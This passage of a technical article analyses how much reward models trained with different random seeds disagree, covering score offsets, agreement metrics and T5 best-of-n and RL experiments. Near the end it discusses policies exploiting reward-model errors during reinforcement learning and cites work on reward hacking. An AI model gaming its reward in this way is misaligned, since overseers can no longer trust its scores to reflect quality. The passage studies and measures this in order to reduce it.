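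Squaring the published figures suggests that roughly 9% of the variance comes from either initial weights or data order alone, and 6% from the other. The remaining 85% or so comes from the particular combination of the two or from rounding, which can't be separated because each combination ran only once. Initial weights that work well with one data order may therefore work badly with another. Some sets of initial weights still did better than others on average, and one was the best of the 25 on two tasks and among the top three on the other two.

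Pretraining shows a similar pattern. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens of web text, varying only the initial weights in five runs, only the data order in another five, and both in five more. The standard deviations of the loss were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082, respectively. If the two sources had added up independently, varying both would have given about 0.0105. However, five runs estimate a standard deviation only to within about 35%, which is too imprecise to establish which source matters more or rule out independent addition. The loss also measures only error in predicting the next token, not how much reward models built on these language models would differ.

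Summers and Dinneen's experiments on image classifiers give clearer evidence that the effects of these sources overlap, because each figure comes from 100 runs. Adding the variances from initial weights, data order, random changes to the images and rounding would give a standard deviation of 0.47 points, but the measured value with all four was 0.26. Once one source has made two runs diverge, another adds little variance.

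A study that changes only the data order may therefore capture most of the seed spread, as Wang and colleagues perhaps did with their ten reward models. This inference is less secure for reward models with little chaos in their training, because the initial weights and the data order could act more independently. A study that varied only one would then miss part of the spread. Ensembles that train several heads on one frozen base model may not vary the data order at all. Varying both sources removes the need to assume that one is enough, and it takes no extra compute.

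The relative effect of initial weights and data order may also depend on the amount of data. In the BERT experiments, the performance gap between the best and worst initial weights was larger than the gap between the best and worst data orders on the three small tasks. On the largest task, with 67,000 examples, the gap between data orders was larger. Dodge and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset has more examples to reorder and gives the model more updates in which to move away from its initial weights. Many preference datasets have about 67,000 examples or more.

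The seed still affects a comparison when both arms use the same one. If the arms use different preference data, the same seed shuffles different pairs, and if their base models have hidden states of different sizes, it also produces different initial heads. Even when the initial weights match, the difference in data may make the two runs diverge for reasons unrelated to the data's content. Matching seeds does no harm, but one matched pair still provides only one draw from each arm.

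The BERT experiments also show why a team needs a rule for failed runs. On the small tasks, some models did little better than always guessing the most common label, which widened the spread. If a developer would discard a reward model with poor held-out accuracy, the null baseline should leave out such models too. The rule for excluding them should be set in advance and applied to every arm. Excluding failed runs is different from picking the best seed, which can distort a comparison between arms. The best BERT model on RTE reached 77.3%, about seven points above earlier published results for the same model and method. Comparing the best of many seeds in one arm with a single run in the other could create a gap of that size by chance alone.

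### Claims about base models need new pretraining runs

Fine-tuning replicas all start from the same pretrained weights, so they cannot show how rerunning pretraining would change the results. With enough replicas, a comparison of two released base models can establish that reward models built on one differ from those built on the other. But each base model comes from a single pretraining run, and two runs with the same architecture and corpus might also differ, so the comparison cannot establish that the architecture or corpus caused the difference.

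Suppose that a team trains n reward models on each of two base models and compares their average scores on some test. Let σ_ft be the standard deviation from fine-tuning seeds and σ_pre the standard deviation from pretraining seeds, and suppose that both are the same for the two base models. For a claim about architectures, the variance of the difference between the two averages is

2 × (σ_pre² + σ_ft² / n).

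For a claim about the two checkpoints, the pretraining runs are part of what the team is comparing, so σ_pre drops out and the variance is 2σ_ft² / n.

If σ_ft is four points, σ_pre is three points and the team trains five reward models on each base, the standard deviation of the difference is 2.5 points for the claim about checkpoints and 4.9 for the claim about architectures. A gap of seven points would therefore be strong evidence for the claim about checkpoints but weak evidence for the claim about architectures. Training a hundred reward models on each base would reduce the standard deviation to 0.6 points for checkpoints but only to 4.3 for architectures. The team also cannot estimate σ_pre from one checkpoint on each side, so it cannot calculate the standard deviation for the claim about architectures.

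The narrower claim is often enough. A developer choosing between two base models to download wants to know how reward models built on those checkpoints behave, and fine-tuning replicas show this. A researcher who wants to explain where a reward model's values come from needs further experiments. The audit of Llama and Gemma reward models by Christian, Thompson and colleagues compares model families that differ in architecture, training text, tokeniser and later training, so even several pretraining runs of each would not show which of these differences mattered. To find out, the researcher would need base models that differ in only one respect, with several pretraining runs of each version.

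Few teams have enough computing power to vary the pretraining seed. For a model of a given size, computation is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. If pretraining uses 15 trillion tokens and reward-model training uses 100 million, one new pretraining run would take about as much computation as training 150,000 reward models. Studies of pretraining seeds therefore use small models, such as those of Kim and colleagues or the grid of T5 models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained.

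Checkpoints from a single training run are a poor substitute for models pretrained with different seeds. Ramé and colleagues started some of their reward models from successive checkpoints of one instruction-tuning run, which made the reward models more diverse. But those checkpoints all came from the same pretraining run, so differences between them can't show what another pretraining seed would have produced. Instruction tuning also has its own seed, so a claim that a particular instruction dataset changes reward models would need several instruction-tuning runs to support it.

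### Resampled data and varied settings are not seed replication

Some researchers train each reward model on a different random sample of the preference data. Bootstrapping draws as many pairs as the original dataset contains, with replacement, so some pairs appear several times and others not at all. A large bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the distinct pairs in the original dataset, and two such samples share about 40% of the original pairs. Gleave and Irving gave each model a random half of the pairs, so two models shared a quarter of the dataset on average.

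The spread among these models reflects both the seed and the differences in their training data. This is useful for a claim about how people collect preferences, because another round of collection would bring in different prompts and judgements. For a claim about two fixed datasets, the spread can be wide enough to hide a real difference. Each model is also trained on fewer distinct pairs than a model that uses the full dataset, so its average behaviour may differ too.

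The seed can also change the data when it affects which pairs annotators see. In a separate test, Melikidze and colleagues kept the candidate responses and their quality scores fixed and ran each of their pair-selection methods with five seeds. The resulting reward models' RewardBench 2 scores had a standard deviation of 0.025 for a method that makes random draws when choosing pairs, and 0.011 for one that always picks the pair with the highest estimated chance of a clear winner. Five training seeds on fixed data also gave 0.011. A claim that the random method produces better datasets should be judged against the 0.025 figure, because each run of the method produces a new dataset.

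Varying the training settings causes a different problem, because the resulting models are not replicas. Ramé and colleagues wanted diverse reward models to average, so they varied the learning rate and dropout as well as the data order and starting checkpoint. A higher learning rate moves the weights further in the same number of updates, so two models with different learning rates can differ systematically, whatever their seeds. The spread also depends on which settings the researcher tries. Learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.00002 might give a narrow spread and rates between 0.000001 and 0.0001 a much wider one, and there is no natural rule for choosing between the two ranges.

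If two laboratories each tuned their own training settings, such as the learning rate, a difference between their reward models may come from the tuning rather than from the data. A team can test this by repeating the comparison under several settings, with several seeds for each. It can then measure the seed spread among models that share a setting, and check separately whether the difference between the compared groups persists when the settings change.

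## Making scores comparable and measuring disagreement

Suppose that three replicas score the same two responses, A and B, to one prompt.

| | Score for A | Score for B | Margin of A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replica 1 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Replica 2 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Replica 3 | 3.1 | 3.4 | −0.3 |
| Variance across replicas | 3.61 | 4.12 | 0.70 |

Replicas 1 and 2 both rank A higher, by almost the same margin, while replica 3 ranks B higher, so two of the three pairs of replicas disagree. In the raw scores for A, however, replicas 1 and 2 are the farthest apart, and replica 3 is halfway between them. Most of the variance in the raw scores comes from differences in the replicas' overall level, which don't affect the ranking.

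### Offsets that the loss does not determine

As noted earlier, adding the same constant to both scores in a pair does not change the Bradley-Terry loss. The constant can also be different for every prompt. If C(x) is any number that depends on the prompt x but not on the response, then

[r(x, A) + C(x)] − [r(x, B) + C(x)] = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The loss is therefore the same for every choice of C(x), so no amount of preference data can determine C(x). Two replicas can have different offsets on the same prompt, and the difference can change from one prompt to the next.

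Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that such a shift also leaves accuracy, best-of-n choices and the ranking of responses to each prompt unchanged. It doesn't change the goal in reinforcement learning either. Every policy must give some response to each prompt, so adding C(x) changes the expected reward of every policy by the same amount.

A reward model trained on numerical ratings usually minimizes the squared difference between score and rating, so its scores can't be shifted by an arbitrary offset without increasing the loss. Eisenstein and colleagues note that scores from models trained on labels for individual responses can be combined without adjustment.

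Standardising each replica's scores over the whole test set does not make them comparable across replicas, because subtracting a replica's overall mean removes only one constant and leaves the offsets that differ between prompts.

### Margins, centring and a penalty in training

The simplest remedy is to compare margins. The variance of a margin is the sum of the two scores' variances minus twice their covariance. In the example, this is 3.61 + 4.12 − 7.03 = 0.70. The covariance is large because a replica that scores A high also tends to score B high.

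With more than two responses to a prompt, a team can centre each replica's scores by subtracting that replica's mean score for the prompt. All replicas must use the same responses for the mean, or the centring introduces new differences. With only two responses, a centred score is half the margin, so its variance is a quarter of the margin's and the two variances should not be compared with each other. In the example, the centred scores for A are 0.6, 0.55 and −0.15, with a variance of 0.18. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compute the mean from separate reference responses, so that no response affects its own baseline.

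The third remedy changes the training. Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) + η (r(y⁺) + r(y⁻))².

Here y⁺ is the preferred response, y⁻ is the rejected one and η is a small positive number. Replica 1's two scores sum to 8.8, and subtracting 4.4 from each reduces the penalty to zero without changing the margin. The paper prints the penalty with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, which would push the sums away from zero. The plus sign is correct in the formula above because training minimises that loss.

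The penalty acts directly only on training prompts, so offsets may still differ on new ones. The training objectives in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* include a looser penalty on the average score in a batch. A high offset on one prompt can then cancel a low offset on another, so this penalty does not make scores for individual prompts comparable.

Offsets also cause problems in ensembles of replicas. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the median and minimum of the scores are meaningless if the models have different offsets. In the example, the median score is 3.1 for A and 3.4 for B, so a median ensemble would rank B higher, although two of the three replicas score A higher. After centring, the medians are 0.55 for A and −0.55 for B, so the ensemble ranks A higher. The mean does not have this problem, because the offsets shift both responses' means equally.

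Centring is the wrong choice when a reward model is used to compare responses to different prompts, as in filtering a training set. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six open reward models to select the top 30% of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts. People had rated the helpfulness of each response from 0 to 4. Centring lowered the average rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points across the six models, and by 0.15 to 0.33 points for the three trained on pairwise preferences. The offsets of these three models therefore carried useful information about which prompts had better responses, even though the Bradley-Terry loss does not determine the offsets. A team that plans to filter data should leave the offsets in and compare the sets of responses its replicas select.

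### A variance study with ten output heads

In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan measured the variance of scores and margins across ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings. They used the four subsets of RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. The rewards were on a scale from 1 to 20.

| Subset | Mean variance of the preferred response's score | Mean variance of the margin | Median variance of the preferred response's score | Median variance of the margin |
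|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 4.44 | 0.01 |

Raw scores varied slightly more across models on Reasoning than on Chat, but margins varied far less on Reasoning. If the two scores in a pair had varied independently and by the same amount, the variance of the margin would have been about 8.4 on Chat and 9.4 on Reasoning. The measured margin variances imply that the two scores had a correlation across models of roughly 0.7 on Chat and 0.99 on Reasoning, assuming that the rejected response's score varied as much as the preferred one's. Judged by raw scores alone, the models would seem to disagree about equally on both subsets.

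The variance of the margin does not measure disagreement about order either. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the models' relative preferences are much more consistent on Reasoning, but consistency also depends on the average size of the margins. On a Reasoning pair with a variance of 0.09 (a standard deviation of 0.3) and a mean margin of 0.15, the normal formula from earlier would give two models a 43% chance of conflicting. On a Chat pair with a standard deviation of 1.54 and a mean margin of 4.6, a conflict would be very unlikely.

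Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) argue in another version of the paper, *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, that the spread in margins reflects real disagreement. The spread does show that the models differ by more than constant offsets, but two models with margins of 2 and 4 have a margin variance of 2 and still prefer the same response.

Both versions describe the ten models as independently trained, but their appendices describe ten output heads on one shared network. The researchers first trained a single reward model from Gemma-2B-IT, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, and stopped when the loss reached 0.3. They then added nine new heads, froze the rest of the network and trained all ten heads for 2,060 steps. Each head has 2,048 weights, so this stage trained 20,480 weights. The loss was the sum of the ten heads' losses, so every head saw the same pairs in the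 same order.

The ten models therefore shared their features and data order, and differed only in the starting weights of their heads, one of which had already been through the first stage of training. The measured spread excludes the additional variation that would come from fine-tuning the whole network ten times, so it could be too narrow as a null baseline for separately trained reward models.

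It could also be too wide, because the heads may have kept much of their random starting weights. The learning rate fell from 0.00001 towards zero. The optimiser, a version of Adam, usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move by roughly 0.01 in total. For a head of this size, the rule in the N+ reproduction would give starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.022. If the new heads' starting weights were similar in size, their final weights still depended heavily on chance.

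The shared network may also explain the low margin variance on Reasoning. With a linear head, the margin is the dot product of the head's weights and the difference between the two hidden states. If the frozen network gives two solutions to a problem nearly the same hidden state, every head will give them nearly the same score, so the margin will vary little across heads even if they prefer different solutions.

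### Differences in scale

Replicas can also differ in scale. Multiplying all of a model's scores by 1.1 enlarges every margin by 10% but doesn't change the order of any pair, so accuracy stays the same. Unlike adding an offset, rescaling changes the Bradley-Terry loss, so training influences the scale, but replicas still end up with somewhat different scales.

*From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* reports the accuracy and average margin size of three Bradley-Terry reward models on 22,561 held-out pairs. It also reports a second set of runs with the same three seeds, batch size, learning rate and schedule.

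| Seed | Accuracy | Average margin size | Accuracy in second run | Average margin size in second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 74.32% | 1.446 | 74.33% | 1.417 |
| 17 | 74.88% | 1.568 | 74.74% | 1.539 |
| 29 | 74.55% | 1.456 | 74.90% | 1.473 |

In the first set, the accuracies differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the largest average margin is 8% above the smallest. Seed 17 gave the largest margins both times, and repeating a seed changed the average by only 1% to 2%. The difference in scale therefore seems to come mostly from the seed.

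Scale differences increase the variance of margins, especially large ones, without reversing any preference. Across the first three runs, the standard deviation of the average margin is about 4.5% of its mean. If scale alone varied by that much, a margin of 9 would have a standard deviation of about 0.4. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues found that the margin varied more across their ten models on the clearest pairs.

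A team can remove differences in scale by dividing each replica's margins by that replica's average margin size. The average should come from separate calibration prompts, because using the test pairs would force the replicas to match on the data meant to reveal their differences. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* uses the same idea to check whether a training method makes a reward model less sensitive to superficial edits or merely shrinks all its scores. It splits the held-out pairs into 11,026 for calibration and 11,535 for evaluation, with no prompt in both.

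The adjustment is imperfect. A replica's average margin may be small because its whole scale is small or because it scores more of the pairs as close, and the average alone doesn't show which. Whether to adjust depends on the intended use. Best-of-n choices do not depend on scale. In reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by 1.08 has the same effect as dividing the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy by 1.08, so a difference in scale can change the resulting policy.

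### Flip rate, top-1 agreement and rank correlation

An offset or a positive change of scale doesn't affect measures based on order, because it can't reverse the ranking of two responses to the same prompt.

The flip rate is the share of preference pairs on which two reward models prefer opposite responses. Two unrelated rankings would give a flip rate of 50%. The measure suits most comparisons of replicas because it uses pairwise comparisons, as training did, and requires no human labels. A team can compute it on any set of response pairs in which both responses answer the same prompt, including responses that a policy generates during reinforcement learning.

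With more than two replicas, the usual summary is the average flip rate over all pairs. If k of K replicas prefer response A, k(K − k) of the K(K − 1)/2 pairs disagree. This is two of three pairs in the opening example, and 21 of 45 if ten replicas split seven to three. Low-precision arithmetic sometimes produces exact ties, and a simple rule is to count a tie in one model as half a flip.

The flip rate does not distinguish close calls from reversals with large margins. Reporting it again for only the pairs on which both models' margins exceed a threshold shows how many flips are not close calls.

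Top-1 agreement is the share of prompts for which two reward models pick the same best response out of n. It suits best-of-n, where the order of the other responses doesn't matter. Unrelated rankings would agree on 1/n of the prompts, or about 6% for n = 16, so agreement should be reported with n and the language model that wrote the responses. Two models may pick different responses even though they score them almost equally. The second model's score for its own pick minus its score for the first model's pick shows how close the two responses are by its scoring. The offset cancels because both scores come from the same model and prompt.

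Rank correlations compare the order of a whole list, and both common versions run from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for opposite ones. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs in the list that both models order the same way minus the share that they order in opposite ways. Without ties, it equals one minus twice the flip rate within the list. Spearman's correlation uses positions. If d is the difference between a response's positions in the two rankings, then for n responses without ties it is

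1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1)).

Squaring d gives extra weight to large differences in a response's rank. The table compares four rankings of the same responses with a model's ranking of P, Q, R, S.

| Other model's ranking, best first | Flip rate | Kendall | Spearman | Same top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q, S, R | 17% | 0.67 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Q, P, R, S | 17% | 0.67 | 0.80 | No |
| Q, P, S, R | 33% | 0.33 | 0.60 | No |
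| Q, R, S, P | 50% | 0.00 | −0.20 | No |

The first two rankings have the same flip rate and correlations, but only one would change which response best-of-n selects. In the last ranking, a single response has moved from first to last place, which lowers Spearman's correlation more than Kendall's. Kendall's correlation is easier to relate to results on preference pairs, while Spearman's is useful when one large change in position matters more than several small ones. Eisenstein and colleagues used Spearman's to track agreement during reinforcement learning, with five responses to each prompt every 2,000 training steps.

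Both correlations should be calculated within each prompt and then averaged, because ranking responses to different prompts in one list brings the offsets back. Differing offsets can lower the pooled correlation between two replicas even if their rankings are identical on every prompt, and similar offsets can raise it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate that 34% to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on one dataset lay between prompts. If half of the variance lay between prompts and two replicas matched perfectly on that half, the ordinary correlation of their pooled scores would be 0.5 even if their rankings within prompts were unrelated.

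When all the answers are to the same prompt, as with the one-word answers that Christian, Kirk and colleagues scored, each model's offset is the same for every answer, so the scores can be ranked without adjustment. But a correlation over all 128,000 answers gives almost no weight to the top hundred. A claim about the highest-scoring words needs a measure restricted to them, such as the number that appear in both models' top hundred.

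### How accuracy limits agreement

Two models agree on a pair of responses if both match the annotator's label or both contradict it, so their accuracies limit how often they can agree. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the errors of image classifiers and people, gives a minimum agreement of |p₁ + p₂ − 1| and a maximum of 1 − |p₁ − p₂| for accuracies p₁ and p₂.

Two reward models that are each 70% accurate can agree on anywhere from 40% to 100% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of pairs and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they agree on 58%.

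| Accuracy of both models | Lowest possible agreement | Agreement if errors are independent | Highest possible agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 52% | 100% |
| 70% | 40% | 58% | 100% |
| 80% | 60% | 68% | 100% |
| 90% | 80% | 82% | 100% |

In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, the first-run accuracies of seeds 7 and 17 only show that the two agree on between 49% and 99% of pairs.

More accurate models agree more often simply because both are usually right. Chance-corrected agreement, or Cohen's kappa, adjusts for this. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) writes it as

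kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), the value for independent errors. Two models with 70% accuracy that agree on 80% of pairs have a kappa of (0.80 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.52. Two models with 90% accuracy that agree on 90% of pairs have a kappa of only 0.44. The more accurate models agree more often, but their errors overlap less than the errors of the other two, relative to chance.

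This correction helps compare agreement between groups of models with different accuracies, but it doesn't completely remove the influence of accuracy. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa is undefined when both models are perfect and can't be high when their accuracies are far apart. If one model has an accuracy of 75% and the other 65%, they can agree on at most 90% of pairs, and kappa can't exceed 0.76. Replicas usually have similar accuracies, so this limit rarely affects them. But when one arm of a comparison is more accurate than the other, the difference in accuracy alone could make agreement between arms lower than agreement within each arm.

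This form of kappa requires labels. Without them, a team can use 50% as the expected agreement if the order of the two responses in each pair is random. Kappa then equals one minus twice the flip rate. This version measures how much more two models agree than two unrelated rankings would, whereas the version with labels measures how much their errors coincide.

Replicas share a base model and preference data, so they tend to find the same pairs difficult and to reject the same wrong labels. Their agreement should therefore be well above the 58% expected from two models with 70% accuracy and independent errors, so neither 50% nor 58% is the right null baseline for replicas. Suppose two reward models built on different base models each have 70% accuracy and agree on 75% of pairs. That is far more than 58%, but if replicas on the same base agree on 90%, the two models disagree two and a half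 times as often as replicas do.

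## How much reward models trained on the same data disagree

The T5 experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues compares pairs of reward models built on the same base model with pairs built on different ones. The base models differ only in their pretraining seed, so chance explains every difference in the results. Few other studies separate the effect of the pretraining seed from that of the fine-tuning seed.

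### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The researchers pretrained T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The pretraining seed also determined which text each model saw, because pretraining stopped before any model had gone through the whole corpus once. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of different text from the effect of different starting weights.

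Fine-tuning each pretrained model five times with different seeds gave 25 reward models for each task and size. These form 300 pairs, of which 50 share a pretraining run and 250 do not.

In the TL;DR task, people compared summaries of Reddit posts, and in the Helpfulness task, they compared replies from an assistant. The third task, XSum/NLI, used labels on individual examples instead of preference pairs, and its models judged whether a summary was consistent with its source. The table gives the mean validation accuracy and the standard deviation across the 25 models.

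| Size | TL;DR | Helpfulness | XSum/NLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.8 ± 0.3% | 66.7 ± 0.7% | 86.7 ± 0.9% |
| Large | 69.3 ± 0.7% | 68.5 ± 0.4% | 88.3 ± 1.2% |
| XL | 71.4 ± 0.8% | 69.2 ± 0.6% | 91.3 ± 0.5% |

On the two preference tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy never exceeds 0.8 percentage points, even with the effects of both seeds included. The researchers also used validation data to choose which checkpoint to keep from each run, which may have narrowed the spread slightly. A developer who saw only these accuracies would have little reason to prefer one of the 25 models to another.

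### Agreement on the best response

The researchers tested how the reward models behave in use by having a language model generate up to 64 summaries of each post. Each reward model then picked the summary it scored highest among the first n. The table shows how often two XL reward models picked the same summary.

| n | Same pretraining seed | Different pretraining seeds | Chance (1/n) |
|---|---|---|---|
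| 2 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 64 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

With 64 summaries to choose from, two reward models built on the same base model pick different ones more than half the time, and two with different pretraining seeds do so about three-quarters of the time. Both kinds of pair still agree far more often than they would by chance. The results on Helpfulness are similar. With 32 replies to choose from, XL models agree on 47% of prompts if they share a pretraining seed and on 35% if they don't.

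Top-1 agreement would fall as n grows even if the models' scores were equally correlated throughout. The best few of 64 summaries usually have closer scores than two summaries picked at random, so a small difference between models is enough to change which one ranks first. Top-1 agreement alone therefore can't show how much the disagreement matters.

### How far a reward model overrates its own choice

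Eisenstein and colleagues also recorded how the other reward models scored each model's choice. The table gives the average scores for the XL models on TL;DR. The last two columns, calculated from those scores, show how much of the selecting model's gain over a single random summary also appears in the other models' scores.

| n | Score from the selecting model | Score from models with the same pretraining seed | Score from models with other pretraining seeds | Gain confirmed, same seed | Gain confirmed, other seeds |
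|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | – |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 | 89% | 76% |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 | 89% | 76% |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 89% | 76% |

The selecting model scores its chosen summary higher than the other models do because it picks the summary it scores highest. Each model's score combines a part that all the models share with a part of its own, and the top-scoring summary tends to be one for which the selecting model's own part is unusually high. Models with a different pretraining seed don't share that part, so on average they score the summary lower, while models with the same pretraining seed share some of it and their scores fall in between.

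The gap between the selecting model and models with other pretraining seeds grows from 0.27 at n = 4 to 0.53 at n = 64, but each doubling of n adds less than the one before. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) analyze a related quantity, the amount by which a selected response's score exceeds its true quality. They prove that if the errors have no heavier tails than a normal distribution, the part of this excess due to selection grows no faster than the square root of log n.

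In an earlier workshop paper, *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, much the same group (Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues) say that best-of-n promotes outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree. In the XL results, the gap between the gain measured by the selecting model and the gain measured by another model grows in points as n increases, but the share of the gain that also appears in the other model's scores hardly changes. This would happen if the other model's expected score were a linear function of the selecting model's score, with a slope of 0.89 or 0.76. Increasing n would then increase the gain and the gap in the same proportion.

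If the models' scores also have equal variance, the slope is the correlation between them. For two normally distributed scores with correlation ρ, the probability that two models order a random pair of responses in opposite ways is

arccos(ρ) / π.

At n = 2, the confirmed shares are 0.90 and 0.76, which predict conflicts on 14% and 22% of pairs. The top-1 results give the same figures. These models therefore seem to disagree because of ordinary noise in their scores, rather than because they diverge sharply on a separate group of summaries.

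### The fine-tuning spread as a null baseline

Two XL reward models with different pretraining seeds pick different summaries 74% of the time at n = 64. The figure is 57% for models that share a pretraining seed and differ only in fine-tuning seed, so changing the pretraining seed adds 17 percentage points to that baseline. At n = 2, it adds eight points to a baseline of 14%.

The confirmed shares at n = 64 give a rough breakdown of the variance in scores for the XL models on TL;DR. About 76% is common to all 25 models, 13% comes from the pretraining seed and 11% comes from the fine-tuning seed. This assumes that all the models' scores have the same variance.

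| Size | Common to all models | Pretraining seed | Fine-tuning seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 80% | 15% | 6% |
| Large | 74% | 19% | 8% |
| XL | 76% | 13% | 11% |

The gap between the selecting model and models with other pretraining seeds persists in larger models. At n = 64, it is 0.28 for the base size, 0.56 for large and 0.53 for XL. The effect of the fine-tuning seed grows with model size, with its share of the variance roughly doubling between the smallest and largest models. Three sizes of one model family are too few to show that this trend would continue. The researchers also used the same learning rate for all three sizes on these tasks, which may have affected larger models differently.

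The estimates for the pretraining seed are less certain than 250 independent pairs would make them, because the pairs at each size come from only five pretraining runs. One unusual run would affect 100 of the 250 pairs.

### Disagreement during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further from its starting point than best-of-n does. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against their TL;DR reward models and found that the average rank correlation between pairs of reward models fell as training continued. It fell most when the penalty for moving away from the starting policy was weak. The correlation was also substantially lower for reward models with different pretraining seeds.

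The correlation may have fallen because the policy moved to texts unlike the training data, where the preference pairs provide little information about which response is better. The policy may also have started to write more uniform summaries, and five similar summaries are harder to rank consistently than five varied ones. The correlation alone doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Scores from another reward model give more direct evidence that the policies were exploiting errors. The researchers trained a larger T5 reward model on the same preference data and used it to evaluate the finished policies. When they trained a policy against one base-size reward model with a penalty weight of 0.1, its summaries scored an average of −0.40 under the larger model. With a weight of 0.01, which let the policy optimize the reward much more strongly, the average was −1.78.

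Averaging the scores of five reward models reduced the damage. At a penalty weight of 0.01, the evaluator's score was −1.31 for policies trained against five models that differed in fine-tuning seed and −0.82 for five that differed in pretraining seed. The problem did not appear with XL reward models in this range. Even with a single XL model, reducing the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the evaluator's score from 0.79 to 1.73. However, the evaluator was trained on the same preferences, so it may share errors with the models it was used to check.

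### The case that seed variance is harmless

Some research on image classifiers suggests that differences between training runs matter less than they seem to. Jordan (2023) calls this variance "harmless and inevitable" in the subtitle of *Calibrated Chaos*. Jordan trained a small classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, changing only the seed. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points, and some runs differed by more than a point.

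Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Their higher scores on the first half came from luck with those particular images, not from better classifiers. Jordan estimates that the standard deviation would be only 0.033 points on an unlimited supply of similar images.

Overall accuracy barely changes between runs because a network's errors on different images are nearly independent. In one example, 36.2% of the runs classified one image correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were unrelated, 22.0% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.8%. Chance differences on individual images therefore largely cancel out over a big test set.

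The same reasoning shows how reward models can disagree often and still have similar accuracies. If a replica ranks response A higher with probability p, the variance of that outcome is p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two replicas conflict. If the outcomes on different pairs are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy across replicas is therefore

√(F / 2N),

where F is the average flip rate and N is the number of test pairs. With a flip rate of 14% and 2,000 pairs, this is 0.6 percentage points. Two replicas could order one pair in seven in opposite ways and still have accuracies within a point of each other. Whenever they conflict, exactly one of them matches the annotator, and over many pairs each is right about equally often.

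This supports part of the claim that seed variance is harmless. A developer who wants only high average accuracy on familiar data has little to gain from trying many seeds, because the top-scoring model will mostly have been lucky on the test pairs. Averaging several replicas can still help, since it cancels some of their individual errors. In the best-of-64 experiment on TL;DR, the larger evaluator preferred the summaries chosen by a single XL reward model to the starting policy's on 85.3% of prompts. Averaging five models raised this to 87.3% if they differed in fine-tuning seed and 90.0% if they differed in pretraining seed.

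The formula can also be used to test whether flips are independent, for any quantity that is a share of prompts. In the invented example from the first section, five replicas preferred the cautious response on between 55% and 66% of 200 prompts, a standard deviation of 4.3 points. Independent flips at a rate of 14% would produce a standard deviation of only 1.9 points, so most of the spread would have to come from some replicas being more cautious than others across many prompts. Neither using more prompts nor the cancellation that keeps accuracy stable would remove such a difference.

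### Does disagreement equal error?

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that two image classifiers trained on the same data with different seeds disagree about as often as each one is wrong. In one experiment on CIFAR-10, networks that differed only in data order had an average error rate of 33.5% and disagreed on 30.2% of images. This relationship would let researchers estimate a model's error rate from disagreement, without labels.

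"Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement" proves that two networks trained on the same data disagree with each other as often as one network errs on test data, on average over training runs, if the group of possible networks is calibrated. For reward models, calibration would mean that when 70% of replicas prefer a response, annotators chose it 70% of the time. With two options, the proof starts from all the pairs on which a share q of replicas prefers the first response. Two replicas picked at random disagree on such a pair with probability 2q(1 − q). Calibration means that annotators also chose the first response on a share q of these pairs, so a random replica disagrees with the annotators at the same rate.

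- By the formula given earlier, two random replicas conflict with probability 2q(1 − q).
- By calibration, annotators chose the first response on a share q of these pairs, and there a random replica is wrong with probability 1 − q. On the other pairs it is wrong with probability q.
- The error rate is therefore q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q), the same as the rate of conflict.

If this held for reward models, they would disagree no more than their accuracy implies. The T5 results provide a rough test. At n = 2, two models that choose different summaries have ranked the pair in opposite orders, so one minus top-1 agreement is a flip rate.

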